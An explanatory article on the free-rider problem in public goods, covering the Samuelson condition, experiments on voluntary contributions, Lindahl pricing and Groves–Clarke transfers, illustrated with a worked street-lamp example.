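# The free-rider problem in public goods and the mechanisms of Groves and Hurwicz

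## Public goods, the efficient amount and the rules for choosing it

All members of a group enjoy a public good in the same amount, and one person's use does not reduce anyone else's. National defence is the standard example, and street lighting, clean air and a drainage system that serves several farms come close. Everyone can use such a good once somebody has paid for it, so each member gains by letting the others pay. If all of them reason this way, the group ends up with too little of the good, or none. This is the free-rider problem. Free riding means paying less, or reporting a lower value, to enjoy a public good at others' expense. From the 1970s on, Edward Clarke, Theodore Groves, John Ledyard, Leonid Hurwicz and others designed rules that use people's reports to set the amount of the good and each person's payment. They aimed to keep self-interest from reducing the amount provided.

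Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, finds the first clear statement of the free-rider problem in English in a 1939 footnote by the public-finance economist Richard Musgrave. Earlier writers had set aside people who use public services without wanting to pay for them as a "pathological group". Musgrave assumed, for the sake of argument, that everyone behaved this way. When many people share a cost, a person who contributes less keeps the money, hardly changes the supply and faces no retaliation. If everyone does the same, the service shrinks. James Buchanan brought the term "free rider" into public finance in 1964.

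### Rivalry and exclusion

Everyday talk of public goods conflates two properties. A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves as much of it for everyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates both. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally can't eat it, but her enjoyment of a Bruckner symphony takes nothing away from him. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he can't stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. A good can have one property without the other. A film is more or less non-rival, but a cinema can keep people out. Fish in open water are non-excludable, but each fish one boat lands leaves one fewer for the others.

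Paul Samuelson gave the theory its modern mathematical form in a 1954 paper, which defined public goods by non-rivalry alone. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, Musgrave was the first to require both non-rivalry and non-excludability, in 1969. Textbooks have mostly adopted Musgrave's verbal definition while using Samuelson's equations.

Non-rivalry affects how much of a good a group should have, because an extra unit benefits everybody at once. Non-excludability means that a person who refuses to pay still gets the good. Economists can therefore work out the efficient amount of a non-rival good without knowing whether people can be excluded from it, but they need to know this to predict who would agree to pay.

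Few goods are purely public. Hindriks and Myles, in their textbook chapter *Public Goods*, point out that a broadcaster can scramble a television signal and that parks and roads get crowded. Critics immediately raised this objection with Samuelson. According to Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, the economist Stephen Enke complained in 1955 that highways, hospitals and most other things governments provide do not fit the definition. Samuelson agreed, and replied that the pure public good was a polar case and that most real spending mixes the two extremes, public and private.

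### The efficient amount

An outcome is efficient if no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. To find the efficient amount of a public good, it helps to assume quasi-linear preferences: a person's payoff is the money value of the public good minus their payment, so income does not affect what the good is worth to them. Write y for the amount of the good, c for the cost of a unit, n for the number of people, v_i(y) for the value that person i puts on y units, and T_i for that person's payment. Person i's payoff is then v_i(y) − T_i. If the payments exactly cover the cost, the payoffs of the whole group add up to

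v_1(y) + v_2(y) + … + v_n(y) − c·y.

This sum is largest where its slope is zero, which gives

v_1′(y) + v_2′(y) + … + v_n′(y) = c.

Here v_i′(y) is person i's marginal value, which is how much a little more of the good is worth to that person. The equation is the Samuelson condition, under which the amount of a public good is efficient when everyone's marginal values add up to the good's marginal cost.

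The same result follows without calculus. Bergstrom's lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* describe two flatmates, Cecil and Dorothy, choosing how large a flat to rent. If an extra square foot costs c and together they would give up more than c to have it, they can both gain by renting it and splitting the cost so that each pays less than the foot is worth to them. If together they would give up less than c, they can both gain by moving somewhere smaller and sharing the saving. There is nothing left to gain only when their two marginal values sum to c. With a private good such as bread, each buyer's own marginal value should equal the cost, because a loaf goes to only one person.

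With quasi-linear utility, each person's marginal value depends only on y. If marginal values also fall as y rises, at most one amount satisfies the condition. Without quasi-linearity, the value of an extra unit to Dorothy also depends on how much money she has left. The efficient amount can then change whenever money changes hands, and nobody can add up marginal values without knowing how much money each person has.

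Even then, everybody must have some money left over. In one of Bergstrom's examples, two people share 3 units of wealth, a unit of the public good costs 1, and each values y units at √y. The efficient amount is 1 unit as long as both keep some private wealth. But if one of them owns everything and spends selfishly, a quarter of a unit is also efficient, because the other would like more but has nothing to offer for it. The assumption looks reasonable for a street lamp that costs a household a small part of its income, but much less so for a national defence budget.

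### Three neighbours and a street lamp

Ana, Ben and Carla live on a dark street. An hour of lighting costs 12. Each of them values y hours at a·y − y²/2, where a is 8 for Ana, 10 for Ben and 12 for Carla. Each person's marginal value is therefore a − y, so each additional hour is worth less than the one before, and additional hours past y = a are a nuisance.

The three marginal values sum to 30 − 3y, which equals 12 when y = 6. Six hours are worth 30 to Ana, 42 to Ben and 54 to Carla, a total of 126. They cost 72, so the neighbours jointly gain 54 compared with a dark street.

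In a second version of the example, a is 6 for Ana, 10 for Ben and 14 for Carla. Only the sum of these figures affects the group's total value, and it is still 30, so the efficient amount is still 6 hours and the gain 54.

| | a, first version | Value of 6 hours | Marginal value at 6 hours | a, second version | Value of 6 hours | Marginal value at 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 30 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
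| Ben | 10 | 42 | 4 | 10 | 42 | 4 |
| Carla | 12 | 54 | 6 | 14 | 66 | 8 |
| Sum | 30 | 126 | 12 | 30 | 126 | 12 |

The two versions differ in who benefits. In the second, Ana wants no more than six hours of lighting, and those six hours are worth 18 to her and 66 to Carla. Splitting the bill equally, at 24 each, makes all three better off in the first version, but in the second it leaves Ana 6 worse off than with no lighting.

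### Samuelson's conjecture

To choose the efficient amount of street lighting, a council needs to know the sum of the three a's. It cannot look this number up, and Samuelson thought that asking people would not help. He wrote in his 1954 paper that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", by which he meant pretending to care less about the good than one does. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the economics prize awarded to Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, quotes this line and treats it as a conjecture that no method of allocating resources can guarantee an efficient level of public goods.

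Samuelson's 1954 paper concludes, "The solution 'exists'; the problem is how to 'find' it" (quoted in Hammond). Samuelson considered indoctrinating citizens to report their values as honestly as a dutiful official would, but saw no reason to expect them to comply. *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods* (Groves and Ledyard, 1977) describes the resulting pessimism as conventional wisdom, so firmly settled that the problem had a name, the free-rider problem.

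### Mechanisms and messages

To test the conjecture, economists first needed a definition of "any method", which Hurwicz supplied in 1960. A mechanism is a set of allowed messages and an outcome function, the rule that turns everyone's messages into an amount of the public good and a payment for each person. Person i's message, m_i, can be almost anything, such as a pledge of money, a vote, a number or a whole schedule of values. Groves and Ledyard remark that the government in their model could be thought of as a computer. It applies fixed rules to the messages it receives and cannot check whether they are true.

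Suppose the council asks each neighbour for their a, treats the answers as true, picks the amount that satisfies the Samuelson condition, and splits the cost equally. The outcome function is y = (m_1 + m_2 + m_3 − 12)/3, and each neighbour pays 4·y. Honest answers produce 6 hours. But Carla, who pays only a third of the cost, would like 8, and if the others are honest she can get 8 by answering 18 instead of 12. Her false signal exaggerates her interest in the good, whereas Samuelson had understatement in mind. Which way people lie depends on the outcome function, so it was worth looking for one that would give them no reason to lie.

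### What people will send

A mechanism only sets the rules of a game, so predicting its result requires an assumption about how people play. Economists use three assumptions, which differ in how much a person has to know.

A dominant strategy is a message that is best for a person whatever the others send. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If both contribute, each gains 25. If only one does, that person pays the whole cost and loses 50, while the other listens free and gains 100. If neither does, both get 0. Bob does better by not contributing, whether Sally contributes (100 against 25) or not (0 against −50). The same holds for Sally, so neither contributes and the station never goes on air. The prediction is strong because it doesn't depend on what Bob thinks Sally will do. The designer hopes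 to change the payments so that telling the truth becomes the dominant strategy.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of messages in which each is the sender's best reply to the others. Unlike a dominant strategy, a best reply may depend on what the others send. Hindriks and Myles, in *Public Goods*, model two consumers who each divide an income between private goods and a public good. How much of the public good each should buy depends on how much the other buys. The equilibrium in their model is inefficient because both would gain if both bought more. People also need to know more to reach a Nash equilibrium than to play a dominant strategy, because each has to guess or learn what the others are sending.

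In a Bayesian equilibrium, each person sends the message that is best for them on average, given shared beliefs about the others' values. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the same prize for general readers, uses the sale of a piano as an example. Erika, the owner, and Peter, the buyer, each name a price, and if his is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Neither knows what the piano is worth to the other. Erika asks for slightly more than her own value because the sales she loses would have earned her next to nothing, and she gets a better price on the rest. Peter bids slightly less than his own value for the same reason. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium a sale happens only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to Peter than to Erika. This threshold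 depends on the beliefs about the values, so a designer who relies on Bayesian equilibrium has to know those beliefs.

Hurwicz's definition allows too many mechanisms to examine one by one, but the revelation principle, a result from the 1970s, narrows the search. Given any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, one can build a new mechanism that asks people for their true values and then sends, on each person's behalf, the message that someone with those values would have sent in the old one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that no one gains by lying to the new mechanism, because a lie only substitutes a message that the person could have sent in the old one and had no wish to. A mechanism with truthful reports can therefore achieve whatever any mechanism can achieve in equilibrium, so a proof that no truthful mechanism can achieve a given outcome shows that no other mechanism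 can either.

The principle guarantees one good equilibrium but does not rule out bad ones. Auctions like the one for the piano tend to have many equilibria, some with hardly any trade. Implementation is the stricter task of designing a mechanism whose equilibria all give the outcomes the designer wants. Maskin gave the first general solution in 1977.

### Four tests

Economists judge a mechanism for public goods by whether it chooses the efficient amount, what happens to the money it collects, who would accept it, and whether real people would reach the equilibrium that theory predicts.

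The efficient amount of lighting for the street is 6 hours in either version. The joint gain at y hours is 54 − 1.5·(y − 6)², so small errors reduce it only slightly. Lighting the street for 5 or 7 hours still yields 52.5 of the possible 54, while no lighting yields no gain.

Budget balance means that the payments add up exactly to the cost of the public good, here 72. If they fall short, someone outside the group has to cover the difference. Any surplus is a loss to the neighbours, but returning it to them can undo the mechanism. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that under the rules Clarke and Groves found, people who expect a share of the surplus no longer have reason to report the truth.

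Voluntary participation holds when nobody ends up worse off than with no public good and no payment, which in the example means a dark street and no bill. The equal split fails this condition in the second version of the example because it leaves Ana worse off. Even when a scheme leaves her better off than in the dark, she might well withdraw if she could do so while the others kept the lamp burning, because she would prefer a lit street and no bill.

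Whether people find the equilibrium is partly a question for experiments. With a dominant strategy, each person can in principle work out alone what message to send, though they still have to recognise that the strategy is dominant. With a Nash equilibrium, people usually need a way to reach it, such as repeated rounds in which they watch and respond to each other. Groves and Ledyard acknowledged that their analysis describes the equilibrium but not how people reach it. They did not suggest putting their mechanism straight into practice, and wrote that the next step would be an explicit process of adjustment. Vernon Smith had already devised such a process for a simpler version of their rule, and the small groups in his experiments reached the optimum quickly.

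## Voluntary contributions and Lindahl prices

The simplest way to pay for the street lamp is to let each neighbour buy as many hours as they like. The lamp is lit for the total number of hours bought, and everyone enjoys all of them. If m_i is the number of hours that person i buys, the outcome function is y = m_1 + m_2 + m_3 and the payments are T_i = 12·m_i, which always add up to the cost. Groves and Ledyard call a government that works this way "naive" because it treats a public good as if it were a private one.

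### Why the street stays dark

Carla pays the full 12 for any hour she buys, so she compares 12 with what the hour is worth to her alone. Her marginal value, 12 − y, equals 12 only at y = 0 and is lower after that, so she buys nothing. Marginal values start at 8 for Ana and 10 for Ben, so they buy nothing either. The street gets 0 hours, and the neighbours forgo a joint gain of 54. If one of them bought some hours anyway, further hours would be worth even less to the other two, so buying nothing is a dominant strategy for all three.

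In the second version of the example, where Carla's a is 14, she buys 2 hours of light. She stops there because her marginal value has fallen to 12, the cost of an hour. She pays 24 for lighting worth 26 to her, while Ana and Ben pay nothing and gain 10 and 18. Voluntary contributions can therefore produce some of a public good if one person wants it enough, but here the person who pays gains the least, and the street still gets 4 hours less light than is efficient.

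Groves and Ledyard explain why voluntary contributions provide too little of a public good. Each person who contributes does so until their own marginal value equals the whole unit cost c. If all n people contribute, their marginal values add up to n·c, whereas the Samuelson condition requires a sum of c. Since marginal values fall as the amount rises, the group has stopped too early. In an example from the University of Arizona's lecture notes *Lindahl Equilibrium*, five lakeside homeowners would together do best to buy 16 tanks of mosquito spray a week at $40 each, but they buy none because the first tank is worth at most $30 to any one of them.

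### What people contribute in experiments

In one test of this prediction, an experimenter gives four students $5 each and lets them put any part of it into a common fund. The experimenter then doubles the fund and divides it equally. A dollar in the fund returns only 50 cents to the student who gave it, so a selfish student keeps everything. But that dollar also pays the other three $1.50 in total, and if all four give everything, each ends up with $10. In a single round, groups typically contribute 40 to 60% of their money, about halfway between complete free riding and the efficient outcome.

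When the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported contributions of this size around 1980, several economists suspected a flaw in the experiments. Mark Isaac, Kenneth McCue and Charles Plott (1985) looked for conditions in which free riding would appear, and their main change was to repeat the decision. Most groups had ten members, and each unit of the good cost $1.30. For half the members, the good's marginal value started at 44 cents and fell by 1.1 cents with each unit. For the other half, it started at 27.6 cents and fell by 0.8 cents. As on the street, no unit was worth its full cost to any one person, even though the efficient amount was about 24 units. In the first period, the groups bought 8.8 units on average and earned 50% of the maximum payoff. By the fifth, they bought 2.1 units and earned 9%.

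Contributions do not always collapse like this. Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas (1984) varied the share of a contributed token's value that returned to the contributor. When 30% returned, contributions fell from 43% of all tokens in the first round to 17% in the tenth. When 75% returned, they fell only from 60% to 57%, although a selfish player would still have given nothing. Larger groups did not free ride more, and at the lower return groups of ten contributed 33% on average, compared with 19% for groups of four.

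Schneider and Pommerehne, in *Free Riding and Collective Action* (1981), tested free riding outside the laboratory. A woman posing as a publisher's representative offered 47 economics students in Zurich advance copies of a textbook by their professor, useful for their coming exams. The students did not know they were in an experiment. First they bid for copies individually, and the ten highest bidders at three universities were to get one. The publisher then offered a copy to everyone if the students could jointly raise 4,200 Swiss francs. Finally, a foundation promised to cover any shortfall, so a student who offered half a franc would still get the book. The average offers in the three rounds were 27.62, 26.57 and 16.86 francs.

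If the first bids measure what the book was worth to the students, they offered 61% of its value even when they could free ride almost completely. Correcting for ten students who bid nothing in the auction but made offers later lowers the figure to 53%. The true share may be lower still, because auction winners paid what they had bid and so had a reason to bid less than their true value. Even so, the average final offer was more than thirty times the minimum, although the students had just been studying the free-rider problem. They faced each choice only once, so the result is compatible with the decline that Isaac, McCue and Plott found under repetition.

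There are two main explanations for contributions that start high and then fall. One is that some people are confused. They do not realise that they would earn more by keeping their money, and they give less as they learn. The other is conditional cooperation, in which people are willing to contribute as long as others do. Conditional cooperators cut back when they see others giving less than they do, so a few free riders can reduce contributions across the whole group. The distinction matters because mistakes should disappear with practice, whereas conditional cooperators might go on paying if they could count on everyone else to pay too.

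To separate confusion from generosity, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had subjects play with computers, which gain nothing from anyone's generosity, and concluded that confusion was important. Wang and colleagues repeated the work with changes, including a quiz about the incentives that subjects had to pass before playing. They reported that only 2.5% of subjects in one study and 4% in another misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) consider this misleading in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*. In the second of those studies, 74% of subjects passed the quiz and then got the comprehension question from the original experiment wrong. They also point to rising contributions among subjects playing with computers. Estimates of the share of confused subjects therefore range from almost none to most, depending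 on the question asked.

*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) provides some evidence against confusion. Contributions in its one-off games did not look random, and the results held after excluding the 2.8% of participants who said they had not fully understood the task. This evidence is limited because people who misunderstand a game often don't know it, and a shared misunderstanding need not produce random choices. The study also found that people did not give more when the return on contributions was higher, whereas subjects in the repeated games of Isaac, Walker and Thomas did.

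Field evidence makes it harder to attribute the decline to learning. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (2026) followed borrowers in group lending schemes, where the stakes are real and people deal with each other for a long time. Cooperation declined, recovered after a restart and declined again, as it does in the laboratory. Someone who had learned that contributing was against their interest would have no reason to start again. The study argues that in group lending, growing rationality or strategic skill cannot be the main source of the decline. It treats conditional cooperation as a plausible explanation but gives a larger role to predictable changes in people's psychological states.

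Goodwill alone does not reliably finance a public good. Researchers have used the voluntary contribution rule as a baseline for more sophisticated rules, including in Paul Healy's experiment comparing five mechanisms.

### Lindahl's personal prices

Under voluntary contributions, each neighbour faces a price of 12 for an hour worth less than 12 to them. In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging people different prices for the same good. His essay, translated as *Just Taxation* (Lindahl, 1958), starts with the problem of dividing the total cost between two groups of taxpayers, one fairly well off and one fairly poor. According to *Justifying the Lindahl Solution as an Outcome of Fair Cooperation* (Buchholz and Peters, 2005), he wanted a division that people would consider just and could therefore accept by free agreement.

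In the version now common in textbooks, someone quotes each neighbour a personal price per hour, and the three prices add up to 12. Each neighbour then says how many hours of lighting they want in total at their own price. If their answers differ, the price goes up for those who want more light and down for those who want less, until everyone asks for the same amount.

A neighbour who takes a price p as given wants light until their marginal value, a − y, equals p, so they ask for a − p hours. At equal prices of 4, Ana asks for 4 hours, Ben for 6 and Carla for 8. If Ana's price drops to 2 and Carla's rises to 6, all three ask for 6 hours and the adjustment stops. The prices 2, 4 and 6 are Lindahl shares, which are personal prices per unit equal to each person's marginal value at the efficient amount. Six hours is efficient because each person's marginal value equals their price and the prices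 add up to the cost of an hour, so the Samuelson condition holds.

For six hours Ana pays 12, Ben 24 and Carla 36, which covers the bill of 72. Each of them gains 18. The gains are equal only because of the formula in the example. Someone who pays a − y per hour for y hours keeps

a·y − y²/2 − (a − y)·y = y²/2,

and a has dropped out. With other value functions the gains would differ, but nobody would lose, because the earlier hours are worth more to each person than the price they pay for them. In the second version of the example the shares are 0, 4 and 8. Ana, who would lose 6 under an equal split, now pays nothing and gains 18.

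Nouweland (2015), in *Lindahl and Equilibrium*, argues that the ratio equilibrium fits Lindahl's ideas better than the textbook version does. The ratio equilibrium assigns each person a fixed fraction of the total cost instead of a price per unit. In the street example, the two concepts give the same payments because every hour costs the same. Under both, Ana pays a sixth of the bill, Ben a third and Carla half.

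Buchholz and Peters show that these shares are the only ones for which the outcome is efficient and people's payments are proportional to their marginal values. Proportionality alone is not enough, since two identical people who pay equal amounts for far too little of the good also satisfy it. As an argument that the shares are fair, this persuades only those who think marginal value is the right measure of benefit. In the second version, Ana pays nothing because a little more light at 6 hours would be worth nothing to her, yet the six hours as a whole are worth 18 to her.

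Lindahl's prices have also become a standard for group decisions in which no money can change hands. In *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2025) give each member of a group a budget of tokens with no other use and a personal price for each option. Members may also buy lotteries over the options. In equilibrium, all members prefer the same lottery among those within their budgets, and no other lottery would bring in more tokens.

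In one of their examples, three colleagues, each with a third of a token, choose between two new offices, north and south. The first colleague likes only north, the second likes only south, and the third likes both but values south twice as much. In one equilibrium, the first colleague faces a price of 1 token for north and zero for south, and the other two each face a price of half a token for south and zero for north. At these prices, all three choose a one-third chance of north and a two-thirds chance of south.

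Gul and Pesendorfer prove that an equilibrium of this kind always exists and is efficient. The equilibrium outcomes match those of a generalized version of John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of people's gains over having no agreement. The budgets serve as bargaining weights. If there were a single prize, a member with a third of the tokens would have a one-third chance of winning it. There are usually several equilibria, and in the office example the probability of south can range from about 58% to 67%.

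In *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election*, Goel, Jiang and Zhou (2026) apply similar prices to committee elections. Each voter has one dollar, and a committee is stable if no group of voters could use its own dollars to buy another committee that everyone in the group prefers. Goel, Jiang and Zhou prove that a stable committee exists in every approval-voting election with at most eight equally weighted voters.

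### Understating one's value

Lindahl's procedure works if people take their prices as given, and Samuelson thought it unrealistic to expect this. The neighbours influence their own prices through what they say. To see what follows, suppose that the council again takes their reported a's at face value and provides

y = (m_1 + m_2 + m_3 − 12)/3

hours, but instead of splitting the cost equally it charges person i a price of m_i − y per hour. The three prices add up to 12 whatever people report, so the budget balances even if everyone lies.

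Suppose Ana and Ben are honest. If Carla reports m, the lamp burns for (m + 6)/3 hours. To get y hours she has to report 3y − 6, and her price is then 2y − 6. Every extra hour she obtains raises her price by 2, and she pays the higher price on all her hours. Her payoff is

12y − y²/2 − (2y − 6)·y = 18y − 2.5y²,

which is largest at y = 3.6. She gets there by reporting 4.8 instead of 12. Her price falls from 6 to 1.2 and her payoff rises from 18 to 32.4. Ana and Ben, who told the truth, now pay more per hour for less light, and their payoffs drop to 6.48 each.

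Ana and Ben can reason the same way. To find the Nash equilibrium, write S for the sum of the other two people's reports. To get y hours, person i has to report 3y + 12 − S and pay a price of 2y + 12 − S, so their payoff is

a_i·y − y²/2 − (2y + 12 − S)·y.

At the best choice of y the slope of this payoff is zero:

a_i − y = (2y + 12 − S) + 2y.

The left side is the person's true marginal value. On the right is their price, which equals m_i − y, plus 2y for the effect of an extra hour on the price of all the others. Replacing the price with m_i − y gives

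m_i = a_i − 2y.

Each of the three therefore understates by 2y, and their reports add up to 30 − 6y. The council's rule then gives 3y = 30 − 6y − 12, so y = 2. Each understates by 4, and the reports are 4, 6 and 8.

| | Honest reports | Only Carla misreports | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports (Ana, Ben, Carla) | 8, 10, 12 | 8, 10, 4.8 | 4, 6, 8 |
| Hours of light | 6 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Prices per hour | 2, 4, 6 | 4.4, 6.4, 1.2 | 2, 4, 6 |
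| Payoffs | 18, 18, 18 | 6.48, 6.48, 32.4 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Joint gain | 54 | 45.36 | 30 |

In equilibrium the prices are back at 2, 4 and 6. Each neighbour understates to get a lower price, but because they all understate equally, no one's price falls, and the lamp burns for only a third of the efficient time. With n neighbours whose values have this form, the same steps lead to 1/n of the efficient amount, so ten neighbours would get a tenth of the light and 19% of the possible gain. Lindahl's rule still does better than voluntary contributions in the first version, where they produce no light. In the second version both rules give 2 hours and a joint gain of 30, but Lindahl's rule spreads the gain evenly.

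The figure of 2 hours depends on what people are allowed to report. Here they choose a single number, and the council assumes that everyone's marginal value falls by 1 with each hour. Thomson (1979), in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*, lets two people report whole demand curves. Honesty is still not an equilibrium, but there are a great many equilibria, ranging from no public good to the outcome that honest reports would produce. The slope of the reports explains much of this range. Carla has little to gain by understating if Ana and Ben report marginal values that hardly fall as the hours increase, because her price then hardly depends on how much light she asks for. She has much more to gain if their reported values fall steeply.

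Thomson also examined trade in private goods between two people and found that it can be manipulated in much the same way. Samuelson had contrasted public goods with private markets, where competition keeps buyers honest, but that contrast holds only when there are many traders. Kenneth Arrow later stated Samuelson's objection to Lindahl's procedure more formally and, according to the University of Arizona notes, drew a less sweeping conclusion from it. The objection applies to Lindahl's way of computing prices from reports. Hurwicz and Mark Walker later designed rules whose Nash equilibria yield the Lindahl shares and the efficient amount of the public good.

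## Groves transfers

Lindahl's rule fails because Carla's report sets her price, which tempts her to lie. Theodore Groves found a way to remove that temptation while working on a problem inside firms. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves 1973) considers an organisation with many self-contained units, such as a conglomerate with separate plants or a planned economy with separate sectors. Each manager knows things about their own unit that the head office doesn't, and the head office has to make a decision that affects every unit. The managers care only about their own pay, so they may gain by lying.

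### A head office and its divisions

Suppose the head office has 10 tonnes of steel to divide between a shipyard and a boiler works. With k tonnes, the shipyard makes a profit of 14k − k²/2 and the boiler works a profit of 10k − k²/2. The firm's total profit is highest, at 99, when the shipyard gets 7 tonnes and the boiler works 3. But only the managers know the figures 14 and 10. If the boiler manager reports 14 instead of 10, the head office splits the steel equally. The profit of the boiler works then rises from 25.5 to 37.5, while the firm's total falls to 95.

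The head office could pay managers who make the right decisions and fire the rest, but it would already have to know which decisions are right. Or it could give every manager a fixed share of the firm's total profit. Each manager would then prefer a total of 99 to 95, and the head office would only have to observe the total. But Groves pointed out that one manager's poor decision would then cut everybody's pay.

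Under Groves's rule, managers keep their own unit's profit. The head office also pays each of them the profit it expects the other units to make, minus a fixed charge. It calculates this expected profit from the messages it receives, assuming that they are honest and that everyone then makes the best decisions. Before the charge, an honest boiler manager gets 25.5 + 73.5 = 99, while one who reports 14 gets 37.5 + 57.5 = 95. Lying therefore lowers the manager's pay by 4, whereas previously it raised it by 12.

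Under both profit sharing and Groves's rule, the boiler manager should be honest if the shipyard manager is. The rules differ when the shipyard manager lies, for example by reporting 18 instead of 14. Under profit sharing, the boiler manager should then report 14 instead of 10, because the two exaggerations cancel out and the steel goes where it earns the most. Under Groves's rule, the boiler manager receives the shipyard's reported profit, true or not, and gets 131 by being honest but only 127 by exaggerating. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* describes honesty as a dominant strategy under the Groves scheme but only a Nash equilibrium under profit sharing. Both results assume that managers don't mind effort.

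The payments can also take the form of prices for the steel. If the fixed charge for the boiler works is 90, which is what the shipyard would earn with all the steel, the boiler manager pays 90 − 73.5 = 16.5 for 3 tonnes, or 5.5 a tonne. The same calculation for the shipyard gives 24.5 for 7 tonnes, or 3.5 a tonne. Groves compared such prices to those of a monopolist who charges each customer differently. He found that enterprises that look identical in advance pay a base price minus a discount that grows with the quantity.

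### A shared input

Steel is a private good, since a tonne used by the shipyard cannot be used by the boiler works. Groves and Loeb (1975), in *Incentives and public inputs*, applied the rule to an input that every firm in a group can use at once. In the model, as d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe it in *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*, each firm reports how its revenue depends on the amount of the input. A central agency then buys the amount that maximises total reported revenue minus cost. It pays each firm the revenue that all the others reported, charges it the entire cost of the input, and subtracts a further amount that the firm cannot influence.

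A firm's own revenue plus these payments equals the profit of the whole group, apart from that last amount. The firm therefore wants the agency to maximise group profit, which the agency can do only if the firm tells it the truth.

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe honesty in this model as a Nash equilibrium, while Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, describes it as a dominant strategy. Here the two descriptions amount to the same thing. Honesty is a best reply to honest firms whatever their true revenues are, so it is a best reply to any revenues they might report.

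### The rule and its proof

For a group of people choosing a public good, let m_i(y) be the value that person i reports for y units, and split the cost equally. Any other fixed shares would do as well. Person i's reported net value is m_i(y) − c·y/n. The council chooses the y that maximises the sum of reported net values, and person i pays

T_i = c·y/n − [sum over everyone else of m_j(y) − c·y/n] + h_i.

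The last term, h_i, may depend on the other people's reports but not on person i's. Payments of this form are called Groves transfers. One choice of h_i gives the pivotal tax that Clarke found independently, and William Vickrey had used the same idea for auctions in 1961. Later writers therefore often use the name Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms.

To see why honesty is a dominant strategy, subtract T_i from person i's true value v_i(y). The payoff is

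[v_i(y) − c·y/n] + [sum over everyone else of m_j(y) − c·y/n] − h_i.

Person i can't change h_i, and affects the remaining terms of their payoff only through y. The council picks the y that maximises those terms with m_i in place of v_i. If person i reports v_i, the council therefore picks the best possible y for person i, and a false report can't lead to a better one. This holds even if the others lie and person i knows nothing about them.

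In the street example, the council again asks the three neighbours for their a's, and each neighbour's share of the cost is 4 per hour. Suppose that Ana and Ben are honest and that h_i is zero. Carla's options include the two lies that helped her earlier, which were exaggerating to 18 under the equal split and understating to 4.8 under Lindahl's rule.

| Carla's report | Hours | Carla's true net value | Ana's and Ben's reported net value | Carla's payoff |
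|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 3.6 | 22.32 | 23.04 | 45.36 |
| 12 (honest) | 6 | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| 18 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 48 |

With an equal split and no transfers, Carla would receive the amount in the third column and would report 18. The transfer in the fourth column takes away more than she would gain from that report. Reporting m instead of her true value of 12 leaves her (m − 12)²/6 worse off, so a small lie reduces her payoff only slightly.

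### Paying for honesty

When h_i is zero, each neighbour's net benefit equals the entire joint gain of 54. The council pays Ana 24 and Ben 12, and Carla pays nothing. The council must also pay the lighting bill of 72, so someone outside the street has to provide 108 in total.

Adding a constant 36 to each payment balances the budget in the example. The payments become 12, 24 and 36, which are the Lindahl payments. But 36 is the right constant only because the joint gain is 54, and the joint gain depends on the a's, which the council does not know without asking. If Carla's a were 15 instead of 12, the efficient amount would be 7 hours, the joint gain would be 73.5 and the same constant would leave the council 39 short.

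A better choice of h_i depends on the other people's reports. In the street example, such a choice can balance the budget whenever the reports call for some light. The three h_i have to add up to twice the joint gain, which is (S − 12)²/3, where S is the sum of the reports. When this expression is multiplied out, each term involves at most two people's reports, so the council can put the term in the h_i of someone whose report it does not contain. But when people may have a wider range of value functions, no choice of h_i always balances the budget.

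Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, calculated the cost of the version with h_i = 0 for a large population deciding whether to build a single project. Each person reports a net value, positive or negative. If the reports sum to at least zero, the project goes ahead and each person receives the sum of everyone else's reports. Total subsidies grow with the square of the number of people asked. Green and Laffont therefore proposed asking a random sample, which reduces subsidies but risks a wrong decision for everyone else.

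They found that the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In one simulation, where the planner had no prior reason to expect the average net value to be positive or negative, the best sample was 238 people from a population of a million and 1,300 from 100 million. They counted every subsidy as a pure loss, although a subsidy mostly moves money from one person to another. A less pessimistic calculation would therefore favour larger samples.

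Sampling also helps with two other weaknesses they noted. In a large population, a report about a yes-or-no project matters only if it tips the decision, so people have little reason to report carefully. Two people can also gain by lying together, although neither can gain by lying alone. If Ana and Ben each add 6 to their reports, the street gets 10 hours of light. With h_i at zero, each receives credit for the other's inflated value and ends up with 90 instead of 54. The true joint gain falls to 30, and outsiders pay the difference. Random sampling would make it harder for such partners to find each other.

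### Why no other efficient rule works

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that any mechanism that always chooses the efficient amount and makes honesty a dominant strategy must use Groves transfers. The designer can therefore choose only h_i.

Their proof allowed people to have any value function, or any continuous one. Holmström pointed out that this matters because honesty must be best for every value function a person might have, so a larger domain (the set of possible value functions) rules out more mechanisms. If a council knew that all its residents' values had the form a·y − y²/2, the proof did not rule out some other kind of payment that would keep them honest.

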